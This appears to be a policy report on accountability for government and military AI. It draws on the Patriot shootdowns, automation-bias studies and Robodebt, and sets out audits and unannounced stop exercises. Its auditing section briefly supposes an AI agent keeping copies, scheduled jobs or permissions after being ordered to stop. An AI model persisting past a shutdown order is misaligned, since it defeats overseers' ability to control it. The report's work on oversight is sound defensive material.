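If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know that, and if the Tornado had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed those rules as a contributory factor.

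The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

Suppose the computer mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If it mistook one in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms, and more than four-fifths of its alarms would be false. A crew trained to trust the system would have had no reason to suspect that so many alarms were false.

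The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. These changes are sensible, but they do not give operators more time to decide, and people under stress can also override a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. The better remedies for lack of time are therefore measures an agency can take in advance, such as tighter criteria, working communications and practice with false alarms.

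Research on the effect of time pressure is less clear than the Patriot case might suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that earlier findings conflict and that the effect may depend on the task. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says overseers face the more ordinary problem of having many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). An observer can check for this by comparing the time staff spend on each case with the time it takes to read the file.

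AI can worsen the problem by increasing the number of decisions each person makes. Kahn and colleagues report that an American Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. That leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

Lack of time is not always the cause, however. Early reports said that Israeli personnel had only seconds to check targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the controversy reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, giving personnel another minute per target would have changed little, because commanders had already decided how much error to allow.

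The Patriot system did not use modern AI in 2003, so engineers could read its criteria and tighten them after the accident. A neural network may have no single rule to correct. The crew's training, lack of communications and one-minute deadline would be equally dangerous with either kind of software.

### The official defers to the machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. They gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the Patriot crew's job. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was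 right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people more willing to follow AI than none. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is uncertain because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer was often the right thing to do, so these percentages are not error rates.

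#### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were also under 26 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

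Those figures include rounds with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap. Even the cadets sometimes followed wrong advice on a task they could check for themselves.

The researchers also recorded rejections of correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds in both groups. This figure probably overstates how often people distrusted the AI. Random assignment implies that about half the rounds had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject nine in ten correct suggestions. The count may include people who kept an answer that already matched the advice.

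Cadets paid more attention than civilians did to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. Civilians changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds. Telling an overseer about a system's test results may therefore help, but perhaps only if the overseer has learned how to use them.

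West Point teaches cadets about AI and military decisions, which may explain why they did better than the civilians. The experiment cannot prove this, because the academy selects its students, the cadets volunteered, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% during practice compared with 52% for the civilians, although the adjusted estimates account for this.

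#### People overseeing newer AI systems

Whether officials intervene depends on effort as well as knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If rejecting an output means filling in a form while accepting it takes one click, an agency can expect more errors to get through. Extra work probably also makes officials less likely to pause a system, though the experiment did not test that.

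*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. One intervention made participants consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers. The paper concludes that it is difficult to help people make such judgments, so an agency should not assume that a second AI-written opinion will fix the problem.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often people agree with AI recommendations, including good ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for the machine's wrong one. An agency that wants to know whether its staff defer too much should use the stricter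 measure.

#### What survey tasks show about trained officers

These tasks are good at isolating a cause because researchers know the right answer, control the advice and can repeat the test on hundreds of people. They can show that people sometimes abandon a correct judgement because a machine's advice contradicts it.

Experiments on automation bias are of limited use for predicting how often a trained officer will defer to an AI system. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker bias or none. The review covers few studies, but it suggests that participants with no stake in a task are a poor substitute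 for officers whose mistakes could kill someone.

Realistic conditions can also make the problem worse. The aircraft experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, whereas an operator in the field may see the AI's answer first. A 12-minute survey also cannot reproduce months of use, in which people learn to trust a system or to ignore it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

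Most importantly, participants could change only their own answers. None of these experiments tested whether someone would switch off a system that colleagues depend on, which takes more confidence and carries more personal risk.

### The official doubts the authority

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients. It averaged a person's annual income across the year, although benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and could produce a debt they did not owe.

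Officials had reason to doubt the Robodebt scheme before it began. In 2014, legal advice within the Department of Social Services was a flat "no" because income averaging would require new legislation, according to The New Daily's *‘Rushed and disastrous’* (2023). The same year, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, objected that the proposal had gone forward without testing by policy, legal or outside experts. Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt under time pressure to proceed. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) takes its accounts of Collins and Ryman from the official inquiry into the scheme.

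The Australian government launched Robodebt in 2015 and ended it in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Albanese Government's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the scheme had more than 500,000 victims and that ministers dismissed or ignored repeated warnings from victims, public servants, community groups and lawyers. That statement comes from the rival party, but the royal commission also documented warnings from inside the departments. The former government and the victims reached a A$1.2 billion settlement, according to The Canberra Times.

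Outside oversight did not resolve the legal doubt either. The royal commission found that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, should have seriously considered getting advice from the government's solicitors, or at least formally recommended that Human Services get external advice. An oversight office that cannot compel answers needs to escalate when the answers it gets are unsatisfactory.

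Under Robodebt, the same legal question returned year after year without a final answer. The royal commission recommended that agencies finalise legal advice within three months or give reasons for leaving it in draft (RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*). It also recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions (The Standard's *Key Findings of the Robodebt Inquiry*).

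The deadline is useful but too slow by itself. At its average rate, Robodebt would have added about 25,000 victims in three months. That supports the model designation's stricter rule of suspending the doubtful part at once, though nobody has shown by experiment that this rule works.

Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, not AI, and anyone with one person's payslips could have shown the error. Modern AI may be harder to check, so doubts about it may last longer. But Australian officials had the legal objection in writing before the scheme began, so the arithmetic was never the main obstacle to stopping it.

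### The official expects to be punished for stopping

Some public servants told the royal commission anonymously that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns about Robodebt, and some left the public service. Staff who see that happen may reasonably conclude that reporting a fault is riskier than staying quiet. They privately distrust the system, but outsiders can mistake their silence for deference to it.

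Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Pausing a system is a visible action by one person, while leaving it running may not look like a decision.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects an official. Suppose she would receive 5 units of blame for an unnecessary pause and 10 for ignoring a real fault, but there is only a 20% chance that anyone would trace the ignored fault to her. Her expected blame for ignoring a real fault is then 2 units. She minimizes her expected blame by leaving the system on until she is about 71% sure that it is faulty. If the agency cuts the blame for an unnecessary pause to 1 unit, that threshold falls to 33%.

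Tracing every ignored fault back to her would also lower the threshold to 33%. Both policies make her more willing to act, but the second does so by making her more afraid of blame. She may respond by avoiding the job, hiding faults or pausing the system whenever anyone complains.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that where managers judge staff by the number of cases they complete, overriding a system should not harm their careers. An agency that sets a visa office a target of 400 cases a week, for example, could lower the target for any week in which someone pauses the tool in good faith. The argument is sensible, but it is not evidence that such protection works. An agency could begin to test this by comparing the number of pauses before and after it changes the targets.

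### Whether naming an official gives false comfort

All five causes support a broader objection to relying on human oversight. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people often cannot do the oversight expected of them. Even so, Green found, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. On this view, an agency that names an official may persuade itself and the public that it has dealt with a problem when it has only assigned the problem to someone.

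Green would put more of the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. Intelligence agencies could rarely do this in public, though a legislative committee with security clearance could do part of the review. Prior approval would have been a strong safeguard against Robodebt because its legal flaw existed from the start. It would help less with a fault introduced by an overnight update, which someone would still have to act on.

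#### The moral crumple zone

The person who has to act may also take the blame for a failure they could not prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the reactor, and a separate tank that stayed full misled the operators. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began. The operators made mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for them.

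Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had spent months studying the causes. Elish thinks misplaced blame is more likely straight after a widely publicised accident. An agency can reduce that risk by establishing who controlled what before it comments on any individual's conduct.

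The Patriot shootings also fit her theory only partly. The crew had little control over the information the system gave them, yet neither Central Command nor the British board scapegoated them. Formal inquiries can avoid scapegoating operators if they look beyond whoever took the final action.

#### The duty to ask questions

A defender of designations can reply that a named official has a reason to ask awkward questions before anything goes wrong, and can refuse the role or stop the system if the answers are poor. When the whole agency is responsible, nobody has a duty to ask them, which is a version of the problem of many hands. The cases support this reply only where the official has the means to act on the answers.

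| Case | Question for the named official | What the official would also have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Why do the criteria cover missiles that Iraq does not have? | Authority to change the criteria before deployment |
| Robodebt | Which law permits income averaging? | Power to suspend the scheme until a lawyer answered |
| Minab, if the reports are right | Who checks that the images of each site are current? | Access to the analyst's 2019 record |

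The Patriot missile system offers the best support for naming a senior official rather than the crew. The Defense Science Board said that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. A senior official who had to answer for the problem by name might have pressed harder for one, whereas naming the crew would only have shown investigators whom to blame.

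Robodebt is the hardest case for the defender. Officials asked the right questions and received a clear legal answer, but the scheme went ahead anyway. A duty to ask would have changed little unless someone could also have suspended the scheme against the wishes of ministers or senior managers. Even with that formal power, officials might not have used it if doing so would have ended their careers.

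The designation should therefore name someone who controls the conditions that matter, who may not be the person working most closely with the system. It should also require a written reply whenever that official asks for more time, better data or a change to the system. If a superior refuses, the record should give the superior's name and reasons, so that an inquiry can hold the superior accountable.

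## Testing and auditing a designation

A designation can look complete on paper and still fail the first time someone needs it. An auditor can test it by questioning the people it names, tracing a complaint, and ordering an unannounced stop. The procedure below applies these tests to the message-ranking model and its model designation. No agency appears to have published the results of such an exercise, so the procedure's time limits are judgements.

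### Questioning the official and following a complaint

The auditor first asks the head of the regional desk what his role is. He should know, without looking it up, that he holds the role, what he may do alone and who acts when he is away. The auditor then asks each deputy the same questions separately, because deputies who disagree about who acts first will probably hesitate at night.

Next, the auditor picks three translators and asks how they would report that one dialect keeps ending up at the bottom of the queue. The auditor then traces a real complaint from the past year from person to person, noting the date of each handover. If there are no complaints, the model may be very good or the translators may not know where to complain, and a planted complaint can show which is true. The auditor should also plant an anonymous complaint, because the official cannot ask its author for details.

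### The unannounced stop exercise

These interviews will put people on alert, so the exercise should come several weeks later. The agency head approves the exercise, and only the agency head, the auditor and an observer in the operations centre know the date. The observer can end the exercise if a real emergency begins.

At 06:00 the auditor replaces the morning test result with a false one of 34 misses out of 100, which is above the designation's threshold for suspension. To rule out a rollback or a limit, the observer tells the engineer that no earlier version will load and that limiting the model will not help. The staff then actually switch the ranking off for one hour.

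| Stage | The stage ends when | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Someone with authority acknowledges it | It does not pass to the first deputy after 30 minutes |
| Decision | That person orders the suspension | They ask permission first, or take more than an hour from the alert |
| Control | The model's scores no longer affect the queue | The model is still ranking messages five minutes after the order |
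| Fallback | Translators are sorting the messages by hand | They do not know that the ranking is off, or cannot cope without it |
| Notice | The deputy director and chief AI officer know | They find out the next day |
| Restart | The deputy director decides on written evidence | She has not decided within a day, or someone restarts the model without her |

The exercise does little harm. An hour without the sound model adds about one missed message, and staff can usually recover it by running that hour's messages through the model afterwards.

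The test could also expose a weakness in the model designation. Each deputy must wait 30 minutes for the person before them, so if the official and the first two deputies are asleep, 90 minutes pass before the duty officer may act as a deputy. Another provision lets him pause the ranking at any time, but that helps only if he remembers that he can. For a result this bad, the alert should go to everyone on the list at once.

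Switching off an entire system for a test is sometimes too dangerous, but an agency may be able to stop part of it. For example, border officers could stop their watch-list tool in one lane during a quiet hour while the ordinary name check keeps running. If that is also too risky, the agency can rehearse every step up to the final command and test that command on a copy of the system. The copy needs the same controls and connections as the live system, or the test will show little about whether the live system can be stopped.

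### Checking the fallback and the records

The designation's threshold of 30 misses is based on an estimate of how well translators sort by hand. The auditor should test their accuracy by mixing 100 messages already known to be important into ordinary traffic. If the translators miss 45, suspending a model that misses 34 would cause more important messages to be missed. The agency would then have to raise the threshold or give the translators more practice.

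Afterwards, the auditor compares the official's log with the observer's notes. If the log records the order at 06:20 but the observer heard it at 06:50, an inquiry relying on a log like this after a real fault would start from the wrong time. The auditor also checks whether the system did anything after the order. For an AI agent, that means looking for copies, scheduled jobs and permissions that were still in place.

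### What counts as a failure

Any of these results should fail the designation outright:

- the named person does not know that they hold the role
- a user's concern never reaches them
- they have to ask someone else's permission to stop the system
- the system keeps working after the order
- the office cannot do its essential work on the fallback

Until the agency passes a repeat test, it should limit the system to work that staff can safely do without it. Late notices and poor records are less serious, and a month is long enough to correct them. The auditor should accept an official's decision not to stop the system if the designation left room for judgement and the written reasons fit what the official knew at the time.

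Passing one exercise is weak evidence that an arrangement works. An arrangement that fails three times in ten will still pass three exercises in a row about a third of the time. An agency would need 14 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in five. No agency will run 14 exercises a year on one model, but it can pool results from systems that share an operations centre and the same kind of control. Each system also needs a new test when its official, vendor or off switch changes.

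### What the rules let auditors see

Under Directive 505, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires intelligence elements to audit their own AI periodically, but sets no interval. It wants each element's own personnel to be able to verify the results. The directive also provides for a central registry of AI models that people across the Intelligence Community can search, although sensitive entries may go into separate registries. An auditor can use the registry to confirm that a model exists and see who runs it. But because the registry lists models rather than uses, one entry might cover many uses, each with a different official.

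Waiver reports, misuse reports and each element's inventory of restricted uses go to officials within the Community. The directive does not require elements to send any of them to Congress or the public. Elements must also normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, which helps after a fault. An auditor can test whether an office could find everyone who relied on a bad output.

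OMB's M-25-21 requires agencies to publish more information, but mostly about civilian systems. They must post an inventory of their AI uses every year and, until 2036, a compliance plan every two years. Nothing in the table below extends M-25-21 to AI used as a component of a national security system.

| Record | Pentagon, apart from its intelligence elements | Intelligence elements |
|---|---|---|
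| Directive 505 audits, registry and reports | Not covered | Required, but not public |
| M-25-21 compliance plan | Required | No stated exemption |
| M-25-21 inventory of individual uses | Exempt | Exempt |
| M-25-21 minimum practices | Required | Exempt |
| Published summaries of waivers and risk determinations | Required | Exempt |

A compliance plan describes what an agency intends to do, and plans vary a good deal. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared four plans. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to grant no waivers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the General Services Administration described how they would handle waivers but did not disclose whether they had any.

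### Audit questions from the Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* in June 2021. GAO wrote it after a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits, and organised it under governance, data, performance and monitoring. The framework is meant for AI programmes in general, so the questions here adapt its four headings to a designation.

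| Heading | Question for the auditor | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Can the person who answers for the system also stop it? | The signed designation and the interviews |
| Data | How would the official learn that the system is receiving data nobody tested it on? | Test sets and samples of recent inputs |
| Performance | Which result obliges the official to act, and who chose it? | The thresholds and the reasons for them |
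| Monitoring | When did someone last limit or stop the system, and how long did it take? | Logs and exercise results |

Auditors should also check that the list of systems is accurate before they sample from it. When GAO used the framework to audit cybersecurity AI at DHS in 2024, the inventory listed only two uses, and officials said one of them was not AI.

### What audits found in 2025 and 2026

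Recent audits have mostly examined policies, inventories and staffing. None appears to have included a stop exercise.

The most relevant audit is GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), published on 14 October. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including two intelligence agencies, about one use each. Four respondents had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An official accountable for one of those three uses might never receive a warning to act on. GAO cautioned that the ten uses cannot represent the whole department.

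Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, which is encouraging only if the bodies meet. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's own working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter fixing how often it should. The office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

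The DHS inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer but identified 20 areas for improvement (Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025)). DHS had at first left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including the facial recognition system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). It had documented another 13 at least a year late and had no standard process for verifying compliance, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. An auditor who sampled only from the public list would have missed the 66 omitted uses.

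Even a complete inventory may contain little information about control of the systems it lists. GAO concluded in February 2026 that the DHS inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points to the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app ICE officers use to identify people by their faces. In that entry, DHS states that monitoring is sufficient but gives no results. It also states that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the models, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates. An ICE official could presumably take the app away from officers, but would need CBP to change a faulty model.

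In the spring, the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact AI uses. By September, its inspector general had concluded that it needed an AI governance board and better classification of such uses (Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The finding does not prove that the agency had overlooked any, but weak classification makes its report of none hard to rely on.

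### What agencies disclosed after the April deadline

After the 3 April 2026 deadline for documenting M-25-21's minimum practices, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the fullest answer. It completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired one use that had been in a pilot. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said it had also removed such uses and that its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring plans were unfinished and no independent review had been completed. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not met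 all the requirements either. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security had posted no update.

FedScoop found one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review, although it classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. The small number of waivers could mean that most agencies complied. But agencies could also avoid the requirements more easily by reclassifying a use as not high-impact, as Energy did with two uses and the Environmental Protection Agency did with a records system.

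DHS published its update months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes two changes that removed safeguards from view:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased its safeguard entries.
- ICE moved a licence plate reader back to a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries too.

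In the update, DHS was more open about a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews. It named the vendor, the risks and the safeguards, but the new entry showed that the tool had been running since June 2025, about a year before the public inventory listed it as in use.

DHS also retired four uses. One was ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. An auditor should treat each retirement as a real case of stopping a system and ask who ordered it, how long it took and what staff did afterwards. The disclosures FedScoop describes do not include this information. For a downgrade, the auditor should compare the old and new entries and ask what changed in the use itself. If nothing did, the old grade should remain until someone justifies the new one.

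### Auditing a classified system

Secrecy limits who can run these checks. The auditor needs clearance for the messages as well as the software, and in a small element the few people who have both clearances may work for the official under review. A team borrowed from another intelligence element would be more independent. Auditors may also lack the tools they need. In GAO's survey, the Marine Corps said the Pentagon's responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment.

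An agency's inspector general is usually the best-placed official outside the chain of command to audit a classified system, because the inspector general is legally independent and has access to secret records. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and inspectors general who can be dismissed this way may be slower to press unwelcome findings. The same month he removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and left it without a quorum. Anyone planning to rely on the board should first confirm that it has a quorum again.

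The congressional intelligence and armed services committees can demand classified briefings and withhold money. They seldom have the staff to test individual systems, so an agency should give them exercise results, including failures, as well as its policies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can impose strict conditions, as it did on the NSA in 2009, but only on activities that come before it.

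GAO can examine some intelligence agencies, as its Pentagon survey shows. Its plan for 2027 to 2032 includes monitoring government AI and hiring AI experts (Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). But GAO depends on agencies to hand over records. When it examined how the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had used its access to data at six agencies, it could not establish the full extent of that access. Agencies withheld records, and two disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). GAO is also slow. Its Pentagon audit took about two years, and the survey answers were 14 months old when the audit was published. An outside audit can show whether an agency tests its designations, but the agency has to do the testing.

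Agencies can publish more than they usually do. In December 2024, DHS (2024) reviewed sensitive uses it had previously kept back and decided that it could disclose at least something about every use that OMB's rules then covered. The Pentagon's inspector general published a redacted evaluation of the department's chief AI office the same year (DoD Office of Inspector General (2024)). An intelligence agency could likewise publish yearly totals:

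- how many systems it runs at each risk level, and how many have a named official with stop authority
- how many unannounced exercises it held, and how many it failed
- the median and longest times from alert to stop
- how many waivers are in force, and how many have lasted over a year

The agency should withhold the names of systems, their thresholds and the result for any single system. An adversary who knew that the ranking model could miss five messages in a hundred without setting off an alarm would know how much tampering might go unnoticed. Totals for many systems reveal much less. If even the totals are too sensitive, the agency can give them to the congressional committees and publish the date it did so.
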